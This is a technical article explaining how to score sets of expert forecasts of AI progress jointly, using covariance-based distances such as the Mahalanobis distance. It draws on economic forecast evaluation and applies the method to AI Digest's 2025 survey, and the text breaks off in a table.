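# Evaluating expert forecasts of AI progress: joint accuracy and bias over time

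## What the surveys ask and what an evaluator has to work with

Since 2016, research groups have repeatedly asked panels of AI researchers, practised forecasters and members of the public how artificial intelligence will develop. The early questions were mostly about dates, such as the year in which machines will be able to do a particular human task. In newer surveys, the same people forecast several measurable quantities at once, such as the best score on a mathematics test at the end of the year, the revenue of the leading AI companies, and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. Accuracy results exist for several of these surveys, mostly question by question.

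Suppose a panel expected the best score on a coding test to reach 80 percent and AI companies' revenue to reach $20 billion, and the year ended at 82 percent and $40 billion (the figures are invented). The panel was close on the test score but predicted only half the actual revenue, and neither result alone shows whether the forecast as a whole was good. Economists have the same difficulty with forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. *Evaluating a Vector of the Fed's Forecasts* (Sinclair, Stekler and Carnow, 2012) proposed treating all the forecasts an organization makes at one time as a single object and comparing it with all the outcomes together. Nobody appears to have published such an evaluation of an AI survey. Attempting one requires a few terms from statistics and a clear view of what the surveys collect.

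### Forecasts, errors and outcomes

An indicator is a measured quantity that a survey asks about, and a forecast vector is the list of forecasts that a person or panel makes at one time for several indicators. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting, published one for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecasts were:

- 24 hours for the longest "time horizon" that the testing organization METR reports, meaning the length of programming task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time;
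- 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests;
- $110 billion for the annualized revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined;
- 2 percent of Americans naming computers and technology as the most important problem;
- a 4-point lead of optimists over pessimists about AI in opinion polling.

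In symbols this is F = (24, 169, 110, 2, 4). At the end of the year, an evaluator can write the outcomes in the same order as a vector A and calculate the forecast errors as e = A − F. An ECI of 172 would give an error of +3. A positive error on a capability indicator means that progress was faster than the forecaster expected, but on public concern it means only that more people were worried than she expected, so the two signs have to be interpreted separately.

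The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date that its outcome refers to. (METR's "time horizon" is an unrelated property of a model.) A survey round is one occasion on which a panel gives its forecasts. A round usually lasts for weeks, so forecasters in the same round may have different information. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and asked about December 31, 2025, so its horizons ranged from about eleven to thirteen months. Halfway through, OpenAI announced its model o3, and the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to 24 percent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* cites a ranking of this round's forecasters that includes 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered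 after it.

Resolving a question means settling it by the observed outcome, which takes more judgement than one might expect. Four questions in that survey asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models in four areas. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework behind those levels and stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four. Binksmith and colleagues then expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to end without an answer too, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists it as a yes. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first gave the year's best score as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6. The correction shifted every respondent's error, defined as outcome minus forecast, by more than six points. OSWorld's designers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so the forecasters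 and the resolvers may not have had the same test in mind.

### How errors vary, and vary together

Variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its own average. Take an invented panel that has forecast a benchmark score and company revenue in three successive years:

| Year | Benchmark error (points) | Revenue error ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 |
| 2 | +3 | +4 |
| 3 | +7 | +15 |

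The average benchmark error is 3 points. The three errors differ from this average by −4, 0 and +4 points. The squares of these differences sum to 32, and dividing by 2, one less than the number of years, gives a variance of 16. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 4 points. The same steps give an average revenue error of $7 billion, a variance of 49 and a standard deviation of $7 billion.

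Covariance extends the calculation to pairs. For each year, the evaluator multiplies the two distances from the average, then adds up the products and again divides by two: ((−4)(−5) + (0)(−3) + (4)(8)) / 2 = 26. A positive result means that the panel's revenue forecasts tended to be low, relative to its usual error, in the same years as its benchmark forecasts. The covariance is in points times billions of dollars, which is hard to interpret, so statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations to get the correlation, 26 / (4 × 7) = 0.93, on a scale from −1 to 1. The covariance matrix is a table of the variances and covariances, here with 16 and 49 on the diagonal and 26 in the other two places. Three years are far too few to trust any of these numbers.

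Binksmith and colleagues plotted how the answers to their questions correlate across respondents and found that most of the correlations were positive. People who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect high scores on others. These correlations are easy to confuse with correlations among a panel's errors, but a plot of one round's answers cannot show whether those errors move together from year to year.

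### What a forecaster hands in

The simplest answer to a survey question is a point forecast, a single number such as "60 percent on OSWorld". An interval forecast adds a range that the forecaster believes will contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80 percent. The widths of two intervals are comparable only if their stated probabilities are the same. Cotra's revenue range of $60 billion to $300 billion runs from her 20th to her 80th percentile, so it is a 60 percent interval, and she would have to widen it to make it an 80 percent interval.

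A full probability distribution divides 100 percent among all possible outcomes. The prediction market site Manifold, where users bet play money, reused a question from a 2026 survey about the year's highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score. At one reading, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* had 18 percent on scores from 165 to 170, 28 percent on 170 to 175, 26 percent on 175 to 180 and smaller amounts on either side. The cumulative probability passes 50 percent between 170 and 175, so the median lies there. Such a distribution contains much more information than its median, but it is still a marginal forecast, which covers one indicator and doesn't show whether a high ECI would go with high revenue.

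Some survey answers look like probabilities but are not. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the surveys below, asked its panel to predict what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance, then reworded its report after readers objected that it was a predicted share of votes. A forecaster could be almost certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, so her answer does not give an evaluator a probability to score.

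Survey organizers usually summarize individual answers by their median, the middle value when the answers are sorted by size. AI Futures Project defines its aggregate as the median of each forecaster's own median. The main reason to use a median is that a few extreme answers barely change it. When a survey covers several indicators, however, the vector of medians may not match any forecaster's view. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40 percent and revenue of $30 billion, a second expects 60 percent and $10 billion, and a third expects 80 percent and $20 billion. The medians are 60 percent and $20 billion, a combination that none of the three expects.

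The medians for different questions come from different sets of respondents, because every question in the 2025 survey was optional. Epoch AI counts 380 answers on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and 317 on revenue. Intervals were also optional. For RE-Bench, 149 respondents gave a valid interval, and 111 did for revenue, so at most 111 people gave valid intervals for every numerical question.

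### Four dimensions, and what an average loses

Sinclair and colleagues describe a database of forecasts by four dimensions: the numbers of variables (J), horizons (H), forecasting occasions (T) and forecasters (N). The traditional summary is the mean squared error, MSE = (1/T) Σ e², where e is the forecast error and the sum runs over the T occasions. This gives one number for each forecaster, horizon and variable, or N × H × J numbers. A panel of 300 people forecasting ten indicators at three horizons produces 9,000 of them, so some further averaging is unavoidable. Which dimension to average over depends on the question, and averaging over any of them loses information.

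Averaging errors over time discards their order. The invented benchmark errors above, −1, +3 and +7, have a mean squared error of about 19.7, and so do the same errors in reverse order, even though the first panel is falling further behind and the second is catching up. Squaring also removes the sign, so the result does not show whether the panel was too cautious or too bold.

Economists have also pooled horizons. Sinclair and colleagues mention studies by Clements, Joutz and Stekler and by Davies and Lahiri that do so while keeping variables separate. Pooling is awkward for AI forecasts because their horizons differ so much in length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question on the share of newcomers among large technology companies' hires in 2026, 2030 and 2040. A panel might do well for 2026 and have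 no idea about 2040, and until the 2040s an average over horizons can include only the nearer dates.

Averaging over forecasters hides their disagreement. If three people forecast 40, 60 and 80 percent and the outcome is 60, the panel's median is exactly right, but two of them miss by 20 percentage points. The median is fine for a reader who only wants the panel's number, but misleading for one who wants to know whether to trust an individual expert.

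The official in the opening example needs the average over variables, which is the least straightforward one to compute. Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha ranked the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasters across several economic variables for one period at a time. An error of 7 points on a benchmark can't be added to an error of $15 billion until both are converted to common units, and even then one bad miss can disappear among several small ones. If two indicators tend to move together, simply adding up their errors also counts much of the same mistake twice.

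### The AI surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, began its expert surveys in 2016 with researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It has repeated the survey since, and in autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top venues. The questions mainly ask when machines will be able to do particular tasks, and eventually all tasks, better or more cheaply than people. Some respondents estimate the year by which this will reach a given probability, while others estimate the probability that it will happen by a given year.

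The forecasting site Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers instead of invited experts. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from the site. Users give a probability for yes-or-no questions and a distribution for numerical ones, and they can revise their answers as often as they like until a question closes. Because there are no survey rounds in the strict sense, an evaluator has to choose which date's forecasts to use.

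In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were experts in these fields and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). They gave probabilities for events and percentiles for quantities. The organizers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. Most of the dangers lie far in the future, but 38 near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

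AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, ran the 2025 survey cited earlier. It recruited respondents mainly through social media, its newsletter and its own contacts, and kept 421 after filtering. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents are not a representative sample of the field. The survey had eleven questions: five on benchmarks, four on OpenAI's risk levels, one on revenue and one on public concern. Respondents gave median estimates for the quantities, and probabilities for the risk levels. The 2026 edition, which closed on January 25, 2026, again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. It includes the ECI and, according to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, the doubling time of METR's time horizon.

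The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to a standing institution. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it into 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. Depending on the question, participants give probabilities, medians or several percentiles. The subject changes from wave to wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a ninth wave on catastrophes and cybercrime, and the tenth covered health, life expectancy and wealth. The institute first repeated a question from the opening wave in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*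 (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The question concerns the impact of AI on society by 2040, so the repetition shows how opinions shifted, but errors can't be measured until then.

### A longer record in economics

Economists have answered the same core questions in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the survey. There have been about 230 rounds, and at the shorter horizons the outcomes are known for nearly all of them. A government office publishes the figures for growth, inflation and unemployment on a fixed calendar. Sinclair and colleagues compare the survey's medians with forecasts by Federal Reserve staff that cover 161 quarters, from the end of 1965 to the end of 2005.

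Economic indicators change too. The data used by Sinclair and colleagues switch from gross national product to gross domestic product in 1992, and from one price index to another in 1996. To handle such changes, they use the figures published about 90 days after each quarter, which follow roughly the definitions the forecasters knew. AI indicators are harder to handle because they change faster. AI Digest's rules for the 2026 question on the ECI already allow for a new method, scale or set of benchmarks before the end of the year, and Manifold's copy of the rules lets the resolver adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

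Only one of AI Digest's two editions has ended, and it yields one error for each indicator. An evaluator cannot compute a variance from a single error, or a covariance for any of the 55 pairs of the eleven questions. The evaluator must therefore take the variances and covariances from another source, such as the indicators' past movements, and assume that they apply to the forecast errors.

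## Measuring how far a set of forecasts lies from the outcome

The invented panel from earlier underestimated the score on a coding benchmark by 2 points and AI companies' revenue by $20 billion. To judge both forecasts together, an evaluator has to combine the two errors, and every way of combining them involves a judgement about which errors are serious.

### From separate errors to one distance

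The squared errors are 4 for the benchmark and 400 for revenue, so squaring makes large misses count more than proportionally.

When a panel has forecast the same indicators on several occasions, the mean-square error matrix, M = (1/T) Σ ee′, summarizes its errors, where e is the vector of errors on one occasion. Each cell is the product of the errors on two indicators, averaged over the T occasions, so the diagonal holds each indicator's mean squared error. The simplest joint measure is the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal. It leaves out the off-diagonal cells, which describe how the errors on different indicators vary together.

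For a single occasion the trace is 4 + 400 = 404. Its square root, 20.1, is the Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between forecast and outcome on a graph with the benchmark on one axis and revenue on the other. Nearly all of this distance comes from revenue, but only because revenue is measured in billions of dollars. If it were measured in trillions, the revenue error would be 0.02, and nearly all of the distance would come from the benchmark.

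Dividing each error by a standard deviation solves this problem. With the standard deviations calculated earlier from the panel's three past errors, 4 points and $7 billion, the errors become 0.5 and 2.86, and their squares add up to 8.4. A miss on a steady indicator now counts for more than an equally large miss on an erratic one. Leaving correlations aside, the method in *Evaluating Wall Street Journal Survey Forecasters* (Eisenbeis, Waggoner and Zha, 2002) puts 45 percent of the total weight on the unemployment rate and 0.13 percent on the yen-dollar exchange rate, which is much harder to predict. The Wall Street Journal divided each error by the variable's actual value, so any variable that ended up near zero could dominate the ranking. It placed a forecaster named Orr among its top six in the July 1999 survey, but Eisenbeis and colleagues placed him 44th, largely because he had expected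 135 yen to the dollar and the rate was 102, a miss of nearly three standard deviations.

Scaling still treats the indicators as unrelated. As Sinclair and colleagues point out, the Euclidean distance is suitable only for independent variables with unit variances. The Mahalanobis distance drops both conditions. Its square is

D² = e′We,

where W is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by W is the matrix version of dividing by a variance. If all the correlations are zero, D² is the sum of squared scaled errors from the previous step. For two indicators with unit variances and correlation ρ, it is

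D² = (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂) / (1 − ρ²).

D² doesn't depend on the units, as long as the evaluator converts the errors and the matrix together. If the errors average zero and have the covariances in the matrix, the expected value of D² equals the number of indicators, which makes that number a natural standard of comparison.

### Why a shared miss costs little

Suppose that the correlation is 0.8. Three pairs of errors then give these results:

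| Errors | Sum of squares | D² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.11 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.78 |

The reason for the difference between the first two rows is easier to see if D² is split into a part for the sum of the errors and a part for their difference:

D² = (e₁ + e₂)² / 3.6 + (e₁ − e₂)² / 0.4.

The denominators are the variances of the sum and the difference. When two indicators usually move together, their sum varies widely (1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6) and their difference varies little (1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4). Errors of (1, 1) have a sum of 2, close to the sum's standard deviation of 1.9. Errors of (1, −1) have a difference of 2, more than three times the difference's standard deviation of 0.63.

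Eisenbeis and colleagues turn such distances into an "accuracy score" by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The score is the percentage of possible forecasts that would have been further from the truth. Errors of (1, 1) score 57 percent, and errors of (1, −1) score 0.7 percent.

The third row of the table is less intuitive, because a forecaster who gets the second indicator exactly right does worse than one who misses both. The coding benchmark example shows the same effect in an extreme form. D² is 41.8 with the covariance of 26 between past errors, but 8.4 when the evaluator ignores the correlation. If the panel had missed the benchmark by 10.6 points instead of 2, D² would have fallen to 8.2, because 10.6 points is the benchmark error expected from the past relationship in a year when revenue beats the forecast by $20 billion.

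Eisenbeis and colleagues defend this property by arguing that a forecast should describe an economy that could exist, and that accuracy on one variable may be luck. Their example is a forecaster named Reynolds, who in July 1999 expected growth of 2.57 percent and unemployment of 4.7 percent. The outcomes were 3.70 and 4.1 percent. Low growth and high unemployment normally go together, so his two errors were consistent with each other, and he ranked fifth by their method and 20th by the newspaper's. This defence is reasonable if the forecast is supposed to describe the whole economy, but it doesn't help a reader who needs only the unemployment figure.

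### Which errors count as normal

All of this depends on the covariance matrix, and economists have built it in several ways.

The simplest source for the variances and covariances is past outcomes. Müller-Dröge, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *Evaluating Forecasts of a Vector of Variables*, calculate them from 20 years of German economic data, so errors count as small if they are small relative to the economy's usual movements. This method needs no record of past forecasts, which is a great advantage for AI surveys. But an indicator can vary a lot and still be predictable. A benchmark score that rises by exactly 10 points every year has a large variance but is easy to forecast. Two such scores would also be perfectly correlated, so their covariance matrix would have no inverse. Yearly changes or deviations from the trend therefore make more sense than levels for indicators with strong trends.

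Past forecast errors measure unpredictability directly, but using them makes a panel's own faults part of the standard. Suppose a panel underestimates everything by about the same large amount each year. If the evaluator builds the matrix from deviations around the average error, that average error gives a large D², say x. If she builds it from the raw products of the errors, as in M, the same average error gives x/(1 + x), which is always below 1. If each panel is judged by its own errors, an erratic panel also gets a more lenient standard than a steady one, so ranking panels requires using the same matrix for all of them.

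Eisenbeis and colleagues combine two sources. One is a statistical model of the American economy, which they simulate 10,000 times to find out how far the variables would stray from even a very good forecast. To its covariance matrix they add the covariance matrix of the forecasts in the survey, on the assumption that shocks to the economy are unrelated to the forecasters' individual deviations. The spread across respondents is available after a single survey round, but the model is a problem for AI, where no equivalent with a comparable record exists. In their data the ranking barely depends on when they estimate the model's matrix: the rank correlation is 0.98 even between versions five years apart. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

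For the Federal Reserve's forecasts, Sinclair and colleagues pool the covariance matrix of the forecasts with that of the outcomes, assuming that both estimate the same underlying matrix. This suits their purpose of comparing average forecasts with average outcomes over many quarters. For a single vector, pooling can give odd results, because cautious forecasters often predict smaller movements than occur, which lowers the pooled variance and increases the distance for a given error. If a benchmark's outcomes have a variance of 25 and its forecasts a variance of 9, the pooled variance is 17, and an error of 5 points gives a squared distance of about 1.5, compared with 1 using the outcomes' variance alone.

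### Twenty-five forecasts of the German economy

Müller-Dröge and colleagues applied the distance to a real competition. Around December 2012, 25 banks, research institutes and advisory bodies forecast eight variables for Germany in 2013: growth in GDP, consumption, investment, exports and imports, plus the government surplus, inflation and unemployment. The researchers compared each institution's vector of eight forecasts with the official figures of February 2014. They also scored the average of the 25 forecasts, a "random walk" that repeated the 2012 values, and a vector of zeros.

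Ranking the institutions on one variable at a time gave contradictory results. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, forecast GDP growth and inflation exactly but ranked near the bottom on the government surplus. It ranked first by Mahalanobis distance, with a D² of 1.2. Below first place, the order depended heavily on the measure. The table below gives ranks among the 25 institutions for two versions of the covariance matrix. The sums of squares were calculated for this report from the study's rounded errors.

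| Institution | Sum of squared errors | Rank by D², 20 years of data | Rank by D², 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesbank | 6.7 | 1 | 1 |
| ING | 4.6 | 5 | 12 |
| Ifo | 12.7 | 2 | 18 |
| Kiel Economics | 21.6 | 3 | 2 |
| IKB | 22.2 | 16 | 4 |

The bank ING has the lowest sum of squares, and George Washington University (2015), summarizing a later version of the study, also names it the best institution by the trace. Most of ING's lead comes from exports and imports, the most volatile of the eight variables, which account for 5.6 of the Bundesbank's 6.7 but only 0.3 of ING's 4.6. Kiel Economics, a private research company, had one of the worst GDP forecasts and ranked no higher than fourth on any variable. But it overestimated both exports (by 2.8 points) and imports (by 3.2), and because German exports and imports usually rise and fall together, D² counts the two errors largely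 as one.

The rank correlation between the 20-year Mahalanobis ranking and a Euclidean one was only 0.38. In the journal version of the study, Sinclair, Stekler and Müller-Dröge (2016) conclude that neglecting the relationships between variables "greatly alters" the result. The choice of years also alters the result. The rank correlation between the 20-year and 10-year versions was 0.62, and Ifo, a research institute in Munich, fell from second place to 18th.

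Müller-Dröge and colleagues attribute the change to the financial crisis, which dominates the shorter period, but that can't be the whole explanation. Greater volatility means larger variances, which on their own would make the distances smaller. Instead, the distances rose enormously, with Deutsche Bank's D² going from 6.5 to 195. A more likely reason is that the shorter period has only ten observations of eight variables, one more than the minimum needed to invert the covariance matrix. In so small a sample, some combination of the variables will appear almost constant by chance, and a forecaster who misses on that combination gets a huge distance.

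With the 20-year matrix, the average forecast had a D² of 2.9. Seven institutions had a lower D², but the mean across institutions was 4.2. The D² of an average forecast can never exceed the average D² of the forecasts in it, whichever matrix is used. Only seven institutions beat the random walk with the 20-year matrix, and only nine with the 10-year matrix (the study's table shows nine, but its text gives eight).

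### Several rounds and several horizons

Averaging D² over many survey rounds does not measure accuracy if W comes from the mean-square error matrix, M, of the same rounds. The average then always equals the number of indicators, however good or bad the forecasts were, because the calculation divides the errors by themselves. To compare two panels on their own errors, economists instead use the determinant of M and usually report its logarithm. For two indicators, the determinant is the product of the two mean squared errors minus the square of M's off-diagonal entry, and it grows with the area that the errors cover on a graph.

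If two panels each have a mean squared error of 1 on both of two indicators, both have a trace of 2. But if the average product of the errors is 0 for the first panel and 0.8 for the second, their determinants are 1 and 0.36. The second panel scores better by the determinant, on the reasoning that someone who knows one of its errors can guess most of the other. In the extreme case this is absurd, because a panel that missed both indicators by the same amount every year would have a determinant of zero, the best possible value, even if it was 30 points off each time.

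Michael Clements and David Hendry extended the determinant to several horizons in 1993. They stacked the errors for every variable and horizon into one long vector and took the determinant of its mean-square error matrix. Their main reason was that rankings based on the trace can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to express the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster's errors on the ECI are 3 and 5 points at the end of two successive years, and another's are 4 and 4. The sums of squares are 34 and 32, so the second forecaster does better. If the same forecasts are expressed as yearly changes, the errors are 3 and 2 for the first forecaster and 4 and 0 for the second. The sums of squares are then 13 and 16, so the first does better. Over repeated rounds, the determinant gives the same ranking for levels and changes.

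Critics, including Robert Engle, have objected that the determinant depends too heavily on errors at the shortest horizon. When the model is perfectly known, the determinant depends only on those errors. Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, reply that the trace then also depends only on those errors, and that real forecasters don't know the model.

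Hendry and Martinez regard the number of observations as the more serious limitation. The estimated determinant is zero whenever the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of rounds. In a simulation with two variables, four horizons and six rounds, the true value (on a scale adjusted for the number of horizons) was 1.21 and the standard estimate was 0. To address this, they use some of the rounds to find the main directions in which the errors vary and the rest to measure how much they vary in each direction, then average over many splits. The estimates were 1.09, 0.35 or 0.02, depending on how many rounds went into the first step. They acknowledge that the method adds no information, although it can often still rank forecasters correctly. An annual AI survey with seven numerical indicators at one horizon, such as AI Digest's 2025 edition, would need seven completed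 rounds with the same questions before the standard estimate could be nonzero.

### The common underestimate

Evaluators of AI forecasts will often suspect that a panel underestimated everything at once, but the Mahalanobis distance gives this kind of error the least weight. Suppose five capability indicators have unit variances and pairwise correlations of 0.8. A panel that underestimates all five by two standard deviations has a sum of squares of 20, four times the expected value. But its D² is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 4.8, slightly below the expected value of 5. Its accuracy score on the scale of Eisenbeis and colleagues would be about 45 percent, which would not look unusual. Adding more indicators of the same kind would hardly change D².

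Some evidence suggests that this is a problem in practice. Martinez (2017), in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, simulated pairs of forecasters that differed in only one respect, with two variables, four horizons and 200 rounds. Tests that allowed for covariances were better than a trace-based test at detecting differences in the variances and correlations of errors, but worse at detecting a difference in bias. Martinez explains that a bias across several variables and horizons also raises the measured covariance between the errors, which partly offsets the bias's effect.

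In the German data, ING was the only one of the 25 institutions that did not overestimate export growth, which was 0.8 percent compared with an average forecast of 3.3 percent. It also came close on imports. But its forecasts were too high for GDP and investment and too low for consumption, and it ranked below institutions that had shared the general optimism about trade.

Defenders of the distance can reply that accuracy and bias are separate questions. D² is the same for e and −e, so it can't distinguish an underestimate from an overestimate, and neither can the trace. An evaluator who suspects a common underestimate would do better to test for it directly. In the five-indicator example, the average error is 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.92, so it lies 2.2 standard deviations from zero. An average that far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3 percent of the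 time. The same errors are not unusual under the general test because it allows for misses in any of five independent directions. The direct test covers only one, which the evaluator has to choose before seeing the outcomes.

This reply is right about testing. It also explains why giving shared misses less weight isn't simply a flaw. If all five errors come from one wrong belief about the pace of progress, counting them as five independent failures exaggerates the evidence against the panel. But the reply does not settle how much a shared miss matters. Müller-Dröge and colleagues concede that the weights should ideally come from the person who uses the forecasts, and that they used historical ones because they did not know who that was. A government that prepares for slow progress and gets fast progress on every indicator may suffer far more than one that finds progress faster than expected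 on some indicators and slower on others. For such a user, D² alone is the wrong measure, and the signed errors should appear next to it.

Errors that forecasters share can also be large enough to show up in D². In January 2001 the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasters largely agreed with one another and were all wrong, and Eisenbeis and colleagues gave low scores across the panel for that survey.

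### Why panel medians are an awkward input

AI surveys mostly ask for medians, while squared distances favour means. If μ is the vector of mean outcomes that a forecaster expects, the expected value of D² for a forecast F is

E(D²) = (μ − F)′W(μ − F) + a constant,

which is smallest when F = μ, whatever the matrix. The median minimizes the expected absolute error on a single indicator instead. For a symmetric distribution the two are the same, but revenue forecasts are rarely symmetric. Take Cotra's median of $110 billion and the ends of her range, $60 billion and $300 billion, and give the three values equal probability as a crude approximation. Their mean is $157 billion, and forecasting the median raises the expected squared error by about a fifth. A forecaster who honestly reports the median, as the survey asks her to, puts herself at a disadvantage.

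The problem also affects indicators that are correlated with revenue. If the revenue forecast is half a standard deviation below its mean, and revenue has a correlation of 0.8 with a benchmark, the benchmark forecast that minimizes E(D²) is 0.4 standard deviations below its own mean. A correct benchmark forecast would give a higher E(D²). Taking the logarithm of revenue makes Cotra's range more symmetric, though not fully. The evaluator then also has to use the logarithm of revenue when calculating the covariance matrix.

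The D² of a panel's mean forecast is never higher than the average D² of its members, but the D² of its median forecast can be. Suppose one of three forecasters is exactly right and the other two both have errors of (1, −1), again with a correlation of 0.8. The median forecast then has errors of (1, −1) and a D² of 10, which is worse than the members' average of 6.7. The mean forecast has a D² of 4.4. An evaluator with the individual answers can calculate both, but many surveys publish only the medians.

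## The 2025 AI forecasting survey scored as a whole

AI Digest's 2025 survey is well suited to joint scoring because the same people forecast several indicators for the same date and nearly all the questions now have an outcome. A few well-known AI researchers published their answers, and Binksmith and colleagues think some of the 421 respondents may have been those researchers' followers.

The respondents expected a lot from AI. The survey asked by what year they saw a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Epoch AI, 90 percent answered 2040 or earlier. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. If even this group underestimated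 progress on some indicator, most other people probably did too.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives the panel's median forecast for each numerical indicator, the best value known when the survey opened, and the best value known after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Indicator | Baseline | Baseline after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (score) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
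| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | same | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code for each task scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so scores are not percentages and a very good system can score above 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level cybersecurity competitions.

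The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the panel was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the panel was 7 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar error in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development. The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was 85 percent, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent.

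Revenue was nearly twice the forecast. The question asked for annualized revenue, so a respondent who gave total revenue for the year would have answered too low. Epoch AI doubts that this misreading explains much of the gap. Of the 33 respondents who explained their answer, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant total revenue for the year, and the rest were vague.

The baseline was a more serious problem. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies' annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, which would have removed about 40 percent of the error in dollars. This assumes that respondents thought in multiples, as many of their explanations suggest. Epoch AI uses a multiple of three, the upper end of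 the growth rates that respondents mentioned, and gets $19.2 billion. Both figures are still far below the actual revenue.

The four questions on OpenAI's risk levels asked for probabilities. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. Epoch AI attributes the low figure on weapons to respondents not expecting models to give much help to people without expert training. The persuasion question, which has no outcome, had a median of 40 percent. The joint score below leaves out all four questions because they need a scoring method for probabilities.

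### A joint score for the five benchmarks

The joint scores that follow are new calculations from Epoch AI's figures, with assumed variances and correlations.

The five errors need a common unit, and one option is to divide each error by the gain the panel expected. On Cybench, the panel expected a gain of 27 points, from 35 to 62 percent. The outcome was 20 points above the forecast, so the scaled error is 20/27, or +0.74. A scaled error of +1 means the gain was twice as large as expected, and −1 means there was no gain.

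A natural rival is a forecast of no change, which repeats the baseline for every benchmark. In the German competition described earlier, a similar forecast beat most of the professional institutions. Here are both sets of scaled errors, using the baselines from before o3:

| Benchmark | Survey median | No change |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | +0.06 | +1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.22 | +0.78 |
| Cybench | +0.74 | +1.74 |
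| OSWorld | +0.35 | +1.35 |
| FrontierMath | +0.02 | +1.02 |
| Sum of squares | 0.72 | 7.64 |

If the scaled errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, their sum of squares is the squared Mahalanobis distance, D². The survey's D² is then about a tenth of the no-change forecast's, and Cybench accounts for three quarters of the survey's D².

Zero correlation is unlikely, because a new model that is better at mathematics is often better at programming too. If we assume a correlation of 0.6 between every pair of benchmarks, the survey's D² rises to 1.41 and the no-change forecast's falls to 3.44. The survey still does better, but only by a factor of 2.4.

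The reason is easiest to see after splitting D² into two parts. If ē is the average of the five scaled errors and ρ is the correlation, then

D² = 5ē² / (1 + 4ρ) + Σ(e − ē)² / (1 − ρ).

The first part measures how far the forecast was off on average, and the second how unevenly it was off across benchmarks.

| Correlation | Forecast | Average error | Unevenness | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
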